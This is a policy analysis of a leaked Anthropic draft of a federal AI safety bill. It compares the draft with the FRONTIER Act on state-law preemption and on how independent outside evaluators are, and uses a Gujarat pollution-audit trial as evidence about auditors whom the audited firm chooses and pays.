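In June Anthropic had written that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate." The draft does not strictly contradict that statement, though Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* treats it as doing so. The draft would itself be a federal law, and Anthropic could call it strong. But the framework also says that Congress should preempt state law only if the federal rules match or exceed the strongest measures in the framework. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, quoted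 that condition and argued that the draft fails it. He is right. The framework opposed preempting claims under state common law, but the draft threatens some of those claims. The framework also asked the government to publish standards for evaluators, and the draft gives Commerce no way to set them.

### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Hashim worries most about how long a weak law would last. The draft does not let Commerce set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and states could no longer fill the gap, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Yet Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI systems might be able to improve themselves without human help as early as next year. Unless it fears how the rules would change, a company that expects AI to advance this quickly has little reason to want rules that only Congress can update.

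Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He thinks it would protect the public less than existing law does, because it takes power from state courts and makes the federal power very hard to use. He also objects that the draft requires the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. This omission may matter less than he fears, because judges normally weigh both harms before issuing such an order, and one who had just found that dozens of people might soon die would be unlikely to ignore the danger. Still, a developer's lawyer could argue that Congress had left out the harm to victims on purpose. Calvin's complaint about state courts is stronger, because the clause would remove a power that states have now.

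Mowshowitz called the draft unacceptable and said Anthropic seemed "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether the government could enforce rules on everyone. He said he had not had time to read the bill and was relying on people who had. His point about timing, which doesn't depend on the bill's details, was that the FRONTIER Act was a compromise from before the summer's attacks and Anthropic was offering something weaker after them.

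Bullock was kinder, and thought Anthropic deserved some credit for "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill", which was more than other frontier developers had produced. He preferred parts of it to the FRONTIER Act, including its rules on evaluators' access to information and its requirement that evaluators work with a developer continuously. But he thought Anthropic's bill was weaker on rulemaking and emergency powers, and that new bills should go further than the FRONTIER Act now that politicians were more worried about AI.

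Anthropic's spokesperson defended the draft as giving the government the ability to "block or deter dangerous deployments". The draft would give Commerce a specific power that no federal law now gives it, but this defense doesn't answer the complaint that the power would be hard to use. By October 20 the company had partly retreated. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it (Hashim and Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash*). He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other criticisms.

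Poor drafting could explain a clause that reached further than Anthropic intended, but it is a less convincing explanation for the missing standards and licenses, because the framework had discussed both at length. The draft suggests that Anthropic wants federal safety rules but also wants to limit how far any government could interfere with its models. OpenAI's position is also less consistent than it first seems. In June it opposed any federal power to block models, but by September it was backing the FRONTIER Act, which contains such a power. Either it had changed its mind after the attack on Hugging Face, or it thought preemption was worth accepting that power.

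### Evaluators that depend on the developer

Both texts rely on outside evaluators to find what developers would prefer to hide, and both let the developer choose and pay them. The payment may not depend on the result, so a developer can't offer a bonus for a favorable report, but it can still hire a more agreeable evaluator when the contract ends.

Anthropic's reported contract with Accenture comes to $200 million a year. Suppose a harsh report raises the chance of losing such a contract from 10% to 40%. The report then costs the evaluator an average of

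30% × $200 million = $60 million

in revenue for each year of the next contract, although no single payment ever depended on a result.

The danger is greater if anyone can become an evaluator. Bullock expects that without licenses, evaluators will compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price". Anthropic calls this problem "evaluator shopping" in its framework and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. It also suggests paying them from a common industry fund. But under the October draft, evaluators certify themselves and work for the developers that pay them.

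The FRONTIER Act has better protections. Commerce would license the evaluators of the largest developers and check their independence. It would revoke an evaluator's license if models the evaluator approved turned out to be inadequately safe, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and recommended a remedy. It could also order a second assessment to check the first. Much of this resembles the early versions of California's SB 813, which also used private certifiers. But the compliance auditors for other large developers would not need a license under the FRONTIER Act.

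The bill also protects licensed evaluators from lawsuits after a disaster. Victims could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. An evaluator that carelessly approved a dangerous model would not be liable. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But immunity removes one of the few financial reasons an evaluator has to risk annoying its client, so careful evaluation would depend mostly on the threat of losing the license.

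### The pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their own auditors. Since 1996 Gujarat had required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured the factory's emissions and sent a report to the state regulator, which could order it to install equipment or close.

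The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. A random 233 of them entered a new system, while the rest went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
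4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. An unusual number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors had made up a number that would pass.

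Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing dishonest people. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much factories typically differ from the average). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

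This trial is much stronger evidence than the comparisons of chemical companies under Responsible Care, because it selected the factories that got the new system by chance. It suggests that Anthropic was right in June to propose random assignment and pooled funding, and that leaving them out of the draft was a serious loss. But most parts of the system started together, so the trial doesn't show how much each contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little without the repeated measurements.

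Gujarat's auditors also had an easier job, because engineers can put a second probe in a chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. There is no such limit for how dangerous an AI model may be, and two honest evaluators could reach different conclusions about the same model. Few organizations have the skills to evaluate models, and assigning evaluators at random achieves little if only three firms are qualified. A second assessment could still show whether an evaluator ran the tests it claimed to have run. Congress could pay evaluators from a levy on developers, and the FRONTIER Act already charges large developers a registration fee.

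### After the November elections

In September, people involved in the negotiations thought only a different bill had a chance of passing before 2027, according to Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were still writing it. Senator Maria Cantwell and some safety groups opposed it and wanted the government to have a larger role in reviewing models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Mowshowitz had warned that the industry would try to get preemption through Congress between the November elections and the start of the new Congress in January.

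Trahan moved in the other direction on November 19, releasing an outline that replaced the FRONTIER Act's ceiling preemption with floor preemption. New York could, for example, demand incident reports within 24 hours even if the federal deadline remained 72 hours. Illinois could keep requiring audits from developers too small for the federal audit rule.

Developers would lose the single national rule that OpenAI asked for in June. They would still benefit from a national minimum, because competitors could not escape it by avoiding the stricter states, but they would have to keep up with changes in every state that wanted stricter rules. A developer that supported the FRONTIER Act mainly for its preemption should now lose interest. If OpenAI still backs the bill on these terms, that would be much better evidence of its concern about safety than its support for the July version. Anthropic should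 find floor preemption easier to accept, since its framework asked for unclear cases to be decided in favor of the states.

Anthropic does not seem to have published a revised draft by early December. Trahan will need to turn her outline into a new bill for the next Congress and find sponsors again.
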